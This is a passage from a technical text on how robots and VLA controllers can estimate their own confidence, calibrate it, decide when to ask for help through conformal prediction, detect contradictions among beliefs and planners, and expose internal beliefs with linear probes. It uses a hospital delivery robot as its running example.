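H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. It is 0 bits for a certain outcome and 1 bit for an even choice between two. If two models each give left and right 50%, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and so does each model's own prediction. The difference, which is the epistemic uncertainty, is zero. If one model is certain of left and the other of right, the average is still an even split, but each model's own entropy is zero, so the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. Models that share training data can also make the same mistake, in which case they agree and the epistemic uncertainty is low even though they are wrong.

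Machine self-confidence is a broader idea, a system's assessment of its own competence at a task. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), a framework developed at the University of Colorado Boulder, divides it into five factors:

- whether the system has interpreted the task as the user intended;
- whether its model of the world is valid for this task;
- how good its solver is, meaning the software that computes the plan;
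- what outcomes it expects from the plan;
- how it has performed on similar tasks before.

Solver quality is a useful addition to the four kinds above. A robot with an accurate map and a clear order could still choose a bad route because its planner ran out of computing time, and the remedy would be to let it plan for longer. A designer can use the framework to decide which figures to show, but still needs to build a separate estimator for each factor and compare its estimates with what happened.

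### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration, the match between confidence and observed frequency, has an exact form. Write C for the reported confidence and Y for the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Perfect calibration means that, for every value c,

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence differs from the actual success rate. It is the average gap between the two across groups of trials with similar confidence. The Brier score is the average of (C − Y)² over all trials, where C is the confidence and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower values are better for both.

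Suppose three robots each make 100 deliveries, 80 of them on time. Robot A reports an 80% chance of being on time for every delivery. Robot B reports 95% for 80 deliveries, of which 76 are on time, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are on time. Robot C reports 95% for every delivery.

| Robot | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.18 |

Robots A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's figures help an operator choose which trips to watch. The Brier score reflects this difference because it is the sum of two parts. Let C be the reported confidence and η the real success rate among trips with that confidence. The first part is the average of (C − η)², which measures calibration. The second is the average of η(1 − η), which is small when the figures separate likely successes from likely failures. Robot C's score is 0.0225 for poor calibration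 plus the same 0.16 as robot A. A robot that reported 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened.

### Confidence from action tokens

VLAs that produce movements as tokens compute a probability for each possible token. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and tested whether the average predicted success. They calculated it before the first movement, when a warning is most useful. They tested four models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, with 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task suite.

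Calibration varied widely across models and tasks. OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of trials that involved different objects, with an ECE of 0.06. On the suite of longer tasks, it succeeded in 53%, with an ECE of 0.38. Its Brier score there was 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 50% every time. UniVLA, another of the models, succeeded in 97% of trials on one suite but had an ECE of 0.16. Almost all of that error must have been underconfidence, because a model that rarely fails can't overestimate its chances by much. A hospital therefore couldn't take a threshold that worked for one model or task and apply it to another.

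In OpenVLA's trials, calibration also changed over the course of the task, improving sharply until about halfway through, then levelling off or getting worse. Zollo and Zemel point out that the probabilities concern the next movement, not the final outcome. After a robot has knocked over a bottle beyond recovery, it may still assign a high probability to its next movement. The halfway point is known only after the task ends, so a monitor running during the task would need to estimate progress.

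Averaging across the dimensions of a movement can hide errors. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions such as gripper opening and wrist rotation, and no dimension was always the worst. In some cases, correcting each dimension separately, using past trials with known outcomes, reduced the error by almost 20% compared with applying one correction to all of them.

Rewording an instruction also changed the confidence figure. The researchers averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of each instruction, while the robot still followed the original wording. This lowered OpenVLA's ECE on one suite from 0.088 to 0.053. Depending on the suite, only 10% to 43% of rewordings led to exactly the same first motion, ignoring the gripper. So part of the apparent uncertainty about the task was sensitivity to phrasing.

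These trials took place entirely in simulation, with models that had already trained on the same kinds of task. They provide little evidence about calibration in a real hospital, where the errors could well be larger.

### Disagreement in flow-based controllers

VLAs such as π0 have no token probabilities to average, because they produce a movement by refining random numbers step by step. At each step, a network computes which way to change the numbers and how fast. These directions and speeds make up the model's velocity field. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) estimates epistemic uncertainty by comparing the velocity fields of two copies of a model. Both copies started from the same base model and were trained further on the same data, each in a different random order.

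The researchers proved that, under certain conditions, the difference between the distributions of movements that two such models produce is

D = ∫₀¹ [s/(1 − s)] E‖u₁ − u₂‖² ds

Here s runs from 0 (random numbers) to 1 (the finished movement), u₁ and u₂ are the two velocity fields, and E is an average over partly formed movements from the first model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The weight s/(1 − s) rises from 1 at s = 0.5 to 9 at s = 0.9, so disagreement counts most when the movement is nearly complete. In practice, the software adds up the weighted differences over ten steps.

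Römer and colleagues tested whether tasks with higher disagreement scores had lower success rates. A rank correlation of −1 would mean they always did. For three models in LIBERO, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.71. The spread of sampled actions was a much worse predictor, with correlations from −0.31 to +0.29, so for one model, tasks with a wider spread tended to succeed more often. The paper calls this a calibration test, but it checks only how the scores rank the tasks. A disagreement score of 3 doesn't correspond to any particular chance of failure, so an engineer has to set a threshold from past runs.

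The same study compared disagreement with two detectors of unfamiliar camera images. The test scenes included harmless changes, such as a piece of fruit in the background. The image detectors correctly let 58% and 54% of successful runs continue, whereas disagreement let 81% continue. A robot that handed over control whenever its surroundings looked new would therefore stop too often. The disagreement score still missed many failures. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failed runs and on successful runs, was 72%, against 50% for guessing. Running the two-model version of the score on the real robot added 89 milliseconds to each round of action generation.

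Disagreement can also help decide which data to collect. When the researchers chose new demonstrations from tasks and scenes with high disagreement scores, average success on three real tasks reached 47% after 150 demonstrations, compared with 39% for the next-best method. But scores also rose when the researchers reworded the instructions, so a high score alone does not show whether the scene or the instruction is the problem. The log still needs a separate entry for what the person meant.

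### The right confidence during a task

Neither method tells an engineer what the confidence figure should be halfway through a delivery, when the outcome is still open. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, answered this by extending the Brier score. Let h<sub>t</sub> be everything the robot has observed and done up to time t, and f(h<sub>t</sub>) its confidence at that moment. The sequential Brier score at time t is the average of (f(h<sub>t</sub>) − Y)² over complete attempts. The confidence that minimises it is

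f(h<sub>t</sub>) = E[Y | h<sub>t</sub>]

This is the probability of success given everything so far, assuming the robot keeps using the same policy. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, it is also the policy's value function, the expected future reward that reinforcement learning programs already estimate.

Suppose the hospital robot is approaching a junction. There is a 70% chance that the side corridor is clear, in which case 90% of such deliveries succeed, and a 30% chance that it is blocked, in which case 40% succeed. Before the junction, the robot's confidence that the delivery will succeed should be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the robot then sees a bed across the corridor, its confidence should drop to 0.40. The earlier 0.75 was still correct, because a correct confidence equals the average of the correct confidences that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities.

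Temporal-difference training uses this relationship by penalising the squared difference between f(h<sub>t</sub>) and f(h<sub>t+1</sub>) at every step except the last, where it compares the confidence with the real outcome. Over many rounds of training, information about the outcome spreads back to earlier steps. The more common method compares the confidence at every step directly with the final outcome.

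Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested both training methods on simulated tasks and on recordings from two real robot arms. One set of recordings contained 532 attempts by OpenVLA at eight tasks. On tasks left out of training, a network that received only OpenVLA's action probabilities had a Brier score of 0.34 with the usual training and 0.19 with temporal-difference training. Averaging the probabilities gave 0.28. Predictors that used the controller's activations did better still, with one version scoring 0.15. Temporal-difference training did not improve every predictor. In simulation, the score of one predictor for π0-FAST, a token-based relative of π0, worsened from 0.15 to 0.16.

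The method needs recorded attempts with known outcomes, and the predictor did not transfer well. A predictor trained on OpenVLA in simulation scored 0.41 on the real arm, again worse than always reporting 50%. A hospital would have to record its own successful and failed deliveries, and probably record more after changing the robot or the controller.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

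Even with calibrated probabilities, a robot needs a rule for when to ask for help. Conformal prediction uses past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate, provided new cases resemble the past ones. It works even if the model's confidences are not calibrated.

Suppose staff have recorded 20 ambiguous orders, along with the model's confidence in each possible destination and the destination the nurse meant. For a target of 90%, the calculation is as follows:

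1. For each past order, compute an error score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the correct destination.
2. Sort the 20 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 20 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 18.9, and round up to 19.
4. Take the 19th smallest score as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.75.
5. For a new order, keep every destination with an error score of at most 0.75, which means a confidence of at least 0.25.

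The nurse now says "take this to the lab". The model assigns confidences of 0.45 to haematology, 0.35 to the blood bank, 0.15 to microbiology and 0.05 to pathology. Haematology and the blood bank remain as options, so the robot asks which of the two the nurse meant. With confidences of 0.80, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.03, only haematology would have remained and the robot could have set off.

If the 20 past orders and the new one come independently from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 21. The chance that it is no larger than the 19th smallest past score, which keeps the correct destination on the list, is therefore at least 19/21, or about 90.5%.

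A much stricter target needs more than 20 past cases, and a 99% target needs at least 99. With only 20, the calculation for 99% uses the 21st smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to keep every destination and ask every time.

### From KnowNo to acting, asking or learning

KnowNo (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, *Robots That Ask for Help*, 2023) brought this method to robots that plan with language models. The model chose among possible plans described in words, and the robot asked for help when more than one plan remained. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) that KnowNo assumed the robot could carry out whichever plan it chose. For example, even if a nurse answered the robot's question correctly, the robot might still be unable to open the laboratory door.

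Their system, uncertainty-aware policy steering, checks both the order and the robot's ability. It works in four stages:

1. The controller proposes ten possible movements.
2. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show, simulates the result of each one.
3. A vision-language model describes the results in words. The software merges matching descriptions and adds the option "none of the above".
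4. A second vision-language model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction decides which options remain.

If only one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and correct the movement, and later trains on the corrections.

Vision-language models often give too much probability to one option. In one example, a person asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements use the right-hand hole. When asked directly, the model gives that hole a high probability. Yuan and colleagues instead had the model list what the person might mean, estimate how likely each meaning was, and judge the movements separately for each meaning. "None of the above" then gets some probability, because the person might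 be left-handed and none of the ten movements uses the left-hand hole.

The system also uses a stricter error score than KnowNo. When several options were correct, KnowNo based the score on the correct option with the highest confidence, so its list should contain at least one correct option. The newer system uses the correct option with the lowest confidence, so its list should contain all of them. A task involves two or three decisions, each dependent on the ones before it, so the researchers gave each past task a single score, taken from its worst decision.

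The calibration used 80 starting scenes with instructions, half of them ambiguous, and a target of 85%. In the 40 trials that followed, a robot arm placed a cup in one of two bins. An earlier steering method without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but by only 15 for ambiguous ones. Asking questions added another 15 points for ambiguous instructions. After training on human corrections, the robot succeeded in 85% of all trials.

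People also had to intervene less, controlling the arm for about 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person decided when to step in and 16% when disagreement among models triggered a request. Each question counted as only one step, which may understate the burden on someone busy, such as a nurse. The test instructions also came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the trial met the method's main assumption by design and does not show how the method would handle new phrasing.

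### When the guarantee fails

The 90% guarantee depends on new cases resembling the old ones. It may fail if the robot moves to another ward, staff start using different names for the laboratories, or engineers retrain the controller. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate their system after retraining because the controller's movements have changed.

The guarantee is also only an average over all orders. Suppose 80% of orders are clear and 20% are ambiguous, and the list contains the correct destination for 97% of the clear orders but only 62% of the ambiguous ones. The overall figure is still 90%, although the robot does badly on the orders for which it most needs to ask. Calibrating the two groups separately would help, but each would need enough past cases of its own.

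The average covers all the sets of 20 past cases that staff might have collected, but a hospital has only one set, so luck in the choice of cases matters too. If no two scores are equal, about one set in 14 gives a threshold that keeps the correct destination less than 80% of the time. A larger set reduces this risk.

Errors earlier in the process can also make the method fail. Yuan and colleagues assume that the world model predicts each result correctly and that the descriptions are accurate. When the arm had to insert a block into a hole, results fell slightly short of the target. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of simulating precise contact. In the laboratory example, the method would fail if the nurse meant a fifth laboratory that was not on the list.

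Even when the guarantee holds, it only keeps the correct option on the list, so a robot that kept every option would meet any target but ask about every order. In one comparison by Yuan and colleagues, using a vision-language model that reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities led to questions nearly 100% of the time. The log should therefore record the options that remained, the threshold and the person's answer. If the correct destination was missing from 20 of the last 100 lists, against a target of 10, staff should suspend the threshold and recalibrate it with recent orders.

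## Checking whether beliefs, plans and modules agree

A robot can be very confident of two things that cannot both be true. Suppose the hospital robot's log gives a 95% chance that the blood sample is in its locker and a 90% chance that a technician has taken it away. At least one figure is wrong, because the chances of two outcomes that exclude each other cannot add up to more than 100%, though either figure would look reasonable on its own. Software can find such faults by comparing the robot's beliefs with each other. It can also compare the steps that different modules recommend, and compare each plan with the one it replaced.

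### Contradictions among beliefs

Checking a robot's beliefs for contradictions requires rules as well as beliefs. If a kitchen robot stores "the bowl is on the plate" and "the bowl is in the drawer", software cannot detect the conflict until someone adds the rule that an object cannot be in two places at once. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true, can then report that the two beliefs and the rule cannot.

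Some contradictions involve three or more beliefs. Suppose the hospital robot stores these:

- a nurse put the sample in the locker at 9:48;
- nobody has opened the locker since;
- the locker is empty.

As with goals, comparing these in pairs would find nothing wrong, but a solver that checks all three together finds the contradiction. It can also reduce a long list of beliefs to a minimal contradictory set, as it does with requirements.

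A binary search can isolate the three beliefs behind a contradiction in a list of 1,000 with about 30 runs of the solver, while removing one belief at a time takes 1,000 runs. The search first finds the shortest stretch from the start of the list that contains a contradiction, which takes about ten runs because each run halves the range. The last belief in that stretch must be part of the contradiction. The software keeps that belief and searches the earlier ones for the next.

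Checking each belief as it arrives makes it easier to find which beliefs conflict. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this method on language models that answer a series of questions. The software adds each answer to the earlier ones and runs the solver again. If the earlier answers were consistent, the newest one must be part of any contradiction.

*Verification of Logical Consistency in Robotic Reasoning* (2016) describes two uses for such checks. Developers can use a counterexample to correct the robot's rules, or the robot can run the check as it works and collect more sensor data when it finds a contradiction. To keep the computation manageable, the method reduces everything to statements that are true or false, which can lose detail, as the mail robot's battery labels did. If two sensors measured the distance to a person as 1.4 m and 0.3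 m, both might produce "a person is within 2 m", and the check would miss the disagreement.

A minimal set does not show which belief is false. In the locker example, the nurse may have used another robot's locker, the latch sensor may have missed an opening, or the weight sensor may have failed. An engineer needs to know where each belief came from and when it applied. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) provides a formal vocabulary for linking a belief to its justification and to the start and end of its validity. Recording these times also prevents false alarms, since a bowl can be on a plate at 10:00 and in a drawer at 10:05.

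Sometimes a robot's belief about where an object belongs is right, but the object is in the wrong place. The home robot in *Deliberative and Conceptual Inference in Service Robots* (2020) stored a preferred location for each object. If it found a requested object elsewhere, it told the user and asked which location to keep. When it noticed other objects out of place, it inferred who might have moved them, such as the user's child, and offered to put them back.

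In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Kostka and Chudziak (2026) used a solver to check beliefs written in ordinary language for contradictions. Three language-model agents supplied food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Software translated each agent's beliefs into logic, and if the solver found a contradiction, a language model explained it to the agent, which then had up to three attempts to correct itself.

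The check prevented some logical errors, but vague wording limited its usefulness, and the effect on the city's health varied between models. The experiment also had no condition in which agents wrote down their beliefs without the solver, so its results cannot separate the benefit of checking beliefs from the benefit of writing them down. Engineers could run the same kind of check on beliefs read from a neural network, although errors in reading them could introduce new contradictions.

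### Modules that recommend different steps

Many robots have two planners. *Mobile Robot Path Planning in Dynamic Environments* (2020) explains that a global planner computes a path to the destination from a fixed map, and a local planner adjusts that path piece by piece to allow for moving objects and the robot's limits on motion. It is normal for the planners to disagree briefly, for instance when the local planner steers round a visitor. If they disagree for longer, one may be using old information, or the two may give risk different weights.

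Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, proposes comparing the first step that each planner recommends. Suppose the hospital robot is at a junction. Over 20 planning cycles, the global planner always recommends the main corridor. The local planner recommends the side corridor in cycles 3–5, 8–16 and 19–20, and the main corridor in the others. They differ in 14 cycles, so

mismatch rate = 14 ÷ 20 = 0.70

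The longest run of disagreement is 9 cycles. The run length matters because seven separate two-cycle disagreements would also give a rate of 0.70. Short, scattered disagreements suggest that the two routes are almost equally good, while a run of nine suggests a lasting cause, such as an outdated map.

Both planners' steps must be in the same terms. If one planner produces a point on the map and the other a steering angle, the software first has to convert both into labels such as "main corridor" or "side corridor". If it compared exact angles, it would count tiny differences as mismatches.

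### Plans that keep changing

Software can measure how much a plan has changed using the Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest steps it must insert, delete or replace to turn the old plan into the new one. Dividing this distance by the length of the plan gives an edit fraction. If 3 steps in a 12-step plan are replaced, the edit fraction is 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25.

The position of the edits matters too. If all three are among the first four steps, the edit fraction for those four steps is 0.75, and the robot may visibly hesitate. Edits near the end may never affect its movement, because it will probably replan before it reaches them. Howard therefore measures the opening steps separately. The software should also remove completed steps before comparing plans. Otherwise, a robot that finishes the first of 12 steps and keeps the other 11 gets an edit fraction of 0.08, even though its remaining plan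 hasn't changed.

### Howard's catalogue of faults

Howard uses these measures in a catalogue of 14 faults that a robot might develop while navigating a grid, and suggests how software could detect and interrupt each one. The table summarises four.

| Fault | Signs over recent planning cycles | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Action flip-flop | The first step alternates between routes whose costs differ by about 1–3% | Keep the earlier choice for a few steps, and switch only for a clear gain |
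| Plan churn | Frequent replanning rewrites the opening steps, but the cost hardly improves | Commit to the opening steps, require a clear gain, and smooth out noisy costs |
| Paralysis | Planning continues without movement or new observations, and standing still costs about as little as the best step | Take the best safe step after a set wait, and raise the cost of standing still |
| Belief incoherence | The local and global planners differ often, in long runs and for substantially different reasons | Combine their costs, let a high risk veto a step, then commit |

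Several of the other ten are variants of these, such as turning back at the entrance to each of two corridors. Another is a loop of positions, which can arise from a rule as simple as always moving to the neighbouring cell with the lowest risk score. Suppose cell A scores 0.1, its lowest-scoring neighbour B scores 0.3, and B's other neighbours score 0.4. The robot moves from A to B, returns to A, and repeats the cycle indefinitely. Forbidding it to undo its last move would break the loop.

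The psychiatric terms for these faults, such as neurosis, hypervigilance and phobia, are Howard's own. He states that fear in a machine is a matter of costs and constraints, not emotion. Roboticists have plainer names for similar problems. Damgaard, Pedersen and Bak (2022), in *Escaping Local Minima via Appraisal Driven Responses*, list "deadlocks", "limit cycles" and "infinite loops", and describe earlier detectors that count visits to each map cell or look for a repeating pattern in the distance to the goal. The *ROS Navigation Tuning Guide* (2017) warns that a robot may move back and forth at a doorway when its local planner produces paths in opposite directions.

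The evidence for the catalogue is thin. Howard reports no trial of the detectors or repairs, even in simulation. His only experiment simulated a learned aversion on a 10 × 10 grid, and he notes this setup was too predictable to produce all the faults. An engineer can use the catalogue as a list of things to measure, but would have to find suitable thresholds and test the repairs.

### What a switching margin changes and what it costs

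A switching margin makes the robot keep its current plan unless a new one is better by at least a set amount Δ:

c<sub>new</sub> ≤ c<sub>current</sub> − Δ

Here c is a plan's predicted cost, such as its travel time. Suppose the local planner at the junction expected the side corridor to save 0.5 seconds in cycles 3–5 and 1 second in cycles 8–16. In cycles 19–20, a trolley entered the main corridor and the expected saving rose to 3 seconds. The edited 12-step plan would have saved 1 second. The table shows the effect of giving the local planner a margin of 2 seconds.

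| Measure | No margin | Margin of 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Longest run of disagreement | 9 cycles | 2 cycles |
| Changes in the local recommendation | 5 | 1 |
| Edit fraction of the 12-step plan | 0.25 | 0 |

The only remaining disagreement is the one caused by the trolley. But the planners' estimates are no closer than before, because the margin only stops the local planner from acting on small differences. The log should keep both the original costs and the recommendation after the margin. Otherwise, an engineer could mistake the lower mismatch rate for an improvement in the map.

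A margin makes the robot lose time when conditions change gradually. Suppose a crowd gathers in the main corridor, and the time saved by taking the side corridor, after subtracting any drive back, grows by 0.5 seconds each cycle. The robot would switch in the first cycle without a margin, but a margin of 2 seconds delays the switch until the fourth. If each cycle lasts a second, the robot drives the wrong way for three more seconds and needs another three to return, so it loses 6 seconds. The robot also misses every saving smaller than 2 seconds, and these could add up over a long trip.

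If a bed suddenly blocks the main corridor, that route becomes worse than the alternative by far more than the margin, and the robot switches at once. Committing the robot to finish its next five steps would be more dangerous, because it might keep driving towards the bed. Howard would let the robot abandon a commitment if it predicts a breach of a safety limit, finds a gain well above the margin or makes an observation that changes the comparison.

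How firmly a robot should stick to a plan depends on its surroundings. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) compared bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Performance depended partly on how fast the environment changed. A hospital might therefore have its robots require a larger margin before switching plans at night than during visiting hours.

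Engineers also use margins in lower-level control. The wheels of the industrial robot in *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) can either turn to a new direction or turn to the opposite one and drive in reverse. An earlier controller switched rapidly between these options when the required turn was close to 90°. The final version changes to reverse only above about 105° and changes back only below about 75°. Stop commands bypass the controller's smoothing, so the robot can still brake fully.

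A margin does not help when the robot loses the information that made it change its plan. *Wavefront Propagation and Fuzzy Based Autonomous Navigation* describes tests in which a robot found its shortest route blocked and set off on a longer one. Its record of the obstacle expired before it had gone far, so it planned a path through the obstacle and turned back. A margin of 2 seconds will not prevent this if the blocked route appears to be a minute shorter. The robot has to keep its record of the obstacle until it is well along the detour or has looked again.

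Smoothing delays a robot's response in a similar way. It replaces each new cost with a running average, which reduces the effect of noise. If the average moves a fifth of the way to the new cost in each cycle, a sudden rise of 10 seconds raises the average by 2 seconds after one cycle and about 6.7 seconds after five.

Arbitration settles a disagreement between modules. Howard proposes a weighted average of the two planners' costs:

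c = αc<sub>global</sub> + (1 − α)c<sub>local</sub>

Suppose the global planner predicts 30 seconds for the main corridor and 34 for the side corridor, and the local planner predicts 36 and 30. If α, the weight on the global planner, is 0.5, the weighted averages are 33 and 32, so the robot takes the side corridor. If α is 0.8, they are 31.2 and 33.2, so it takes the main corridor. The choice changes at α = 0.6, so the log needs to record α for anyone to understand why the robot chose a corridor. Howard would raise α when uncertainty is high or a hazard is near, and lower it when the local sensor data is fresh and accurate.

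Averaging is unsuitable if only one planner has detected a bed. In Howard's scheme, a high global risk estimate can block the local planner's suggestion. The hospital robot would also need a high local risk estimate to block the global planner's suggestion, because its local planner has the newer data.

### Evolved test worlds

Repairs for individual faults can leave a larger problem in place. A robot might face a long series of near ties, each too brief to trigger a detector, and still arrive late. To find such cases, Howard proposes genetic programming, a method that repeatedly selects and varies the best members of a population. Here, the population consists of test worlds, and the best ones are those in which the robot does worst:

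1. Software generates worlds with different maps, risks, sensor noise and disturbances.
2. The unmodified robot software runs in each world several times.
3. Each world scores points for delays in giving aid, failure to proceed when a safe step exists, wasted energy and signs of the catalogued faults.
4. The software varies and recombines the highest-scoring worlds, then repeats the test.

The result would be a collection of situations that reliably cause failures. Howard suggests placing a small, readable set of rules between a learned controller and the motors to correct its behaviour in these situations, then training the controller to imitate the corrected behaviour. Developers would accept a repair only if it reduced the fault measures throughout the collection, did no harm on ordinary tasks, and the improvement disappeared when they removed the repair. The last condition shows that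 the repair, and not some other change, caused the improvement.

Howard has not reported any results from this method either. A search for the worst case could produce situations unlike any hospital, so staff would have to check that they are plausible. Even if the search found no failure, one could still exist.

### Coherent beliefs that are false

A robot can pass every comparison between its beliefs, modules and plans if they all share the same error. In Howard's simulation of a learned aversion, for example, an agent looked for food on a grid where it could see every food cell but not which ones were poisonous. After eating poison or finding little food, it stored a penalty for the cells involved and counted it against later routes through them.

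In one case, the agent took 12 moves to a food cell it could have reached in 10. Its log recorded a cost of 20.153 for the chosen route, 12 for distance and 8.153 for remembered bad experiences. The agent did not hesitate, repeat itself or keep rewriting its plan. Its action followed from its costs, but the costs exaggerated the danger of the shorter route. The log recorded that route's cost as 10, without the penalty, so a reader could not work out how far the penalty would have to fall before the agent chose it.

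Howard classes this as belief incoherence because a planner that considered only distance would recommend a different first step. The mismatch appears only if someone runs such a planner for comparison. Developers of the hospital robot could do this by planning each trip again without learned penalties and recording the extra distance, which was 20% in the simulation. A large extra distance would not prove the penalty wrong, since the avoided corridor might be dangerous. But if the robot never goes there, it cannot detect that the danger has passed, so staff would need to arrange a supervised trip.

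An agent can also keep a false belief after receiving an observation that contradicts it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that act in simulated households through text alone. In one example, an agent reads that a knife is on the table, but reasons that it still needs to find one and searches elsewhere. Its belief and action agree, so only a check that includes the latest observation would expose the error.

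The researchers collected 100 cases of this kind and asked the agent a yes-or-no question about the relevant fact at three points in each. They subtracted the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes", then corrected for any bias in the question by subtracting the same difference measured without the agent's history. They reversed the sign if the true answer was no, so a positive value always meant a correct belief. The values were close to zero before the agent acted and strongly negative just afterwards, when it had formed a wrong expectation. They rose slightly after the agent received the observation but stayed negative.

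Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. When they cut the history to the last two turns, it persisted in 95% of the cases, so a long history was not the main cause. The 95% does not measure how common the problem is, because they had selected cases in which the agent ignored an observation.

The study uses the agent's answers to questions, not its activations. The answers matched the agent's next written thought in 96% of cases where that thought implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". But the same model produces both, so their agreement does not show what determined the action. Adding a correct description of the surroundings to the agent's history provided stronger evidence. The belief values became positive and the agents succeeded more often, although the description may also have helped in other ways.

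To reduce belief inertia, Wang and colleagues had agents state what they expected, compare it with the observation and update a written summary of their beliefs. On household tasks unlike those in training, this raised the success rate of one trained model from 70.8% to 79.1%. A larger model that received only new prompts improved from 55.7% to 56.4% on another set of household tasks, which is one more success in 140 tasks.

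With the published prompt for these tasks, the model gives its expectation after the observation has arrived, when it could adjust its account of what it expected. Logging each of a robot's predictions before the movement can avoid this. If the hospital robot predicts that a detour will use 9 percentage points of charge and the detour uses 12, the ratio of actual to predicted use is 1.33. Howard proposes flagging such a ratio when it stays high. One high reading might come from a heavy load, but ten in a row in the same corridor would suggest that the planner's estimate is wrong, even if every module agrees with it.

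## Reading beliefs and subgoals from a neural network

To compare a robot's beliefs or check its predictions, an engineer needs a record of them. A VLA doesn't store either in a labelled place, so the engineer has to estimate them from its activations. A linear probe is trained to predict a fact that the engineer chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activations into recurring patterns, which someone then has to interpret.

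### Training a linear probe

Suppose the hospital robot has an arm, and a VLA uses it to load sample tubes into the locker. An engineer who wants the log to show whether the VLA has registered a tube in the gripper can train a probe as follows:

1. Choose the facts and write each as a statement that is true or false at any moment, such as "the gripper holds a tube".
2. Run the controller and label every time step of each rollout, meaning one complete attempt at a task. In a simulator, a program can work out the labels from the positions of objects. On a real robot, people or extra sensors have to supply them.
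3. Record the activations of each layer at the same time steps.
4. Split the data by whole rollout into a training set and a test set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a probe that trained on some frames of a rollout could score well on the rest without learning anything general.
5. Drop facts that hardly ever change, because a probe can get them right by always giving the same answer.
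6. Rescale the activations to a common range and train the probe.
7. Compare its test score with simple baselines, such as always giving the most common answer, or a probe that receives only the arm's position and the time elapsed.

The probe computes

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations from one layer, W has a row of weights for each fact, and b has an offset for each fact. For each fact, the weighted activations and the offset are added up, and the function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−a</sup>) turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only three activations, 0.5, −1.2 and 2.0, and the weights for "holds a tube" were 1, 0.5 and 1, with an offset of −0.5. The total would be 1.4 and the reading about 0.80. Training changes only W and b, not the controller.

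To probe for a quantity such as progress through a task, engineers leave out σ. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) does this to monitor π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers can also train a probe to predict failure, using the outcome of each rollout as the label.

Engineers keep the probe linear so that it can compute little on its own. A larger network might calculate a fact from raw details in the activations even if the controller never does. Based on tests on a vision-language model, *Cosine Misleads* (2026) describes rescaling as essential for a similar reason. Without it, a probe's accuracy depends more on the size of the activations than on the information in them.

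### Probing OpenVLA

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) followed most of these steps with OpenVLA in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*. They used ten simulated tasks in which an arm picks up one of two black bowls and puts it on a plate, and ran each task until they had five successful rollouts. A program labelled 224 facts about objects, such as whether a bowl was on the plate, and 12 about actions. The action facts covered which object the gripper held and which object the arm should move towards next, which is a simple kind of subgoal.

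OpenVLA's language model produces 33 sets of 4,096 activations, one set from its input layer and one from each of the 32 later layers. Lu and colleagues trained two probes on each set, one for object facts and one for action facts, making 66 in total. They excluded facts that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of training frames, and did not rescale the activations.

Probe accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers and clearly lower in the first. Lu and colleagues had expected object facts to be easiest to read in early layers and action facts in later ones, but they found no such pattern. They suspected that their data made probing too easy, because every object except the two bowls started in the same place in all ten tasks, and the destination was always the plate.

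The paper reports no baseline, so a score of 0.90 is also hard to judge. A fact that is true in 3% of frames passes the filter, and a program that always answered "false" for it would be right 97% of the time, though its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The weaker results in the first layer suggest that the probes on later layers found something, since a constant answer would score the same in every layer.

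The subgoal readings warrant particular caution. The label "should move towards the plate" came from the simulator's state, not from anything inside the controller. In these tasks, the arm's next destination after lifting a bowl was always the plate. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the grasp, even if OpenVLA represented no subgoal.

### From probe to belief store

Lu and colleagues connected their probes to DIARC, the robot architecture whose goal manager checks orders against forbidden states. A person chooses a command on screen, and DIARC passes it to OpenVLA. At each step, the software takes activations from two layers, one that works best for object facts and one that works best for action facts. The probes turn these activations into 0s and 1s, and a DIARC component converts each 1 into a statement such as grasped(bowl_1) for the belief store. DIARC can then check these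 statements for contradictions, but Lu and colleagues left intervention to future work.

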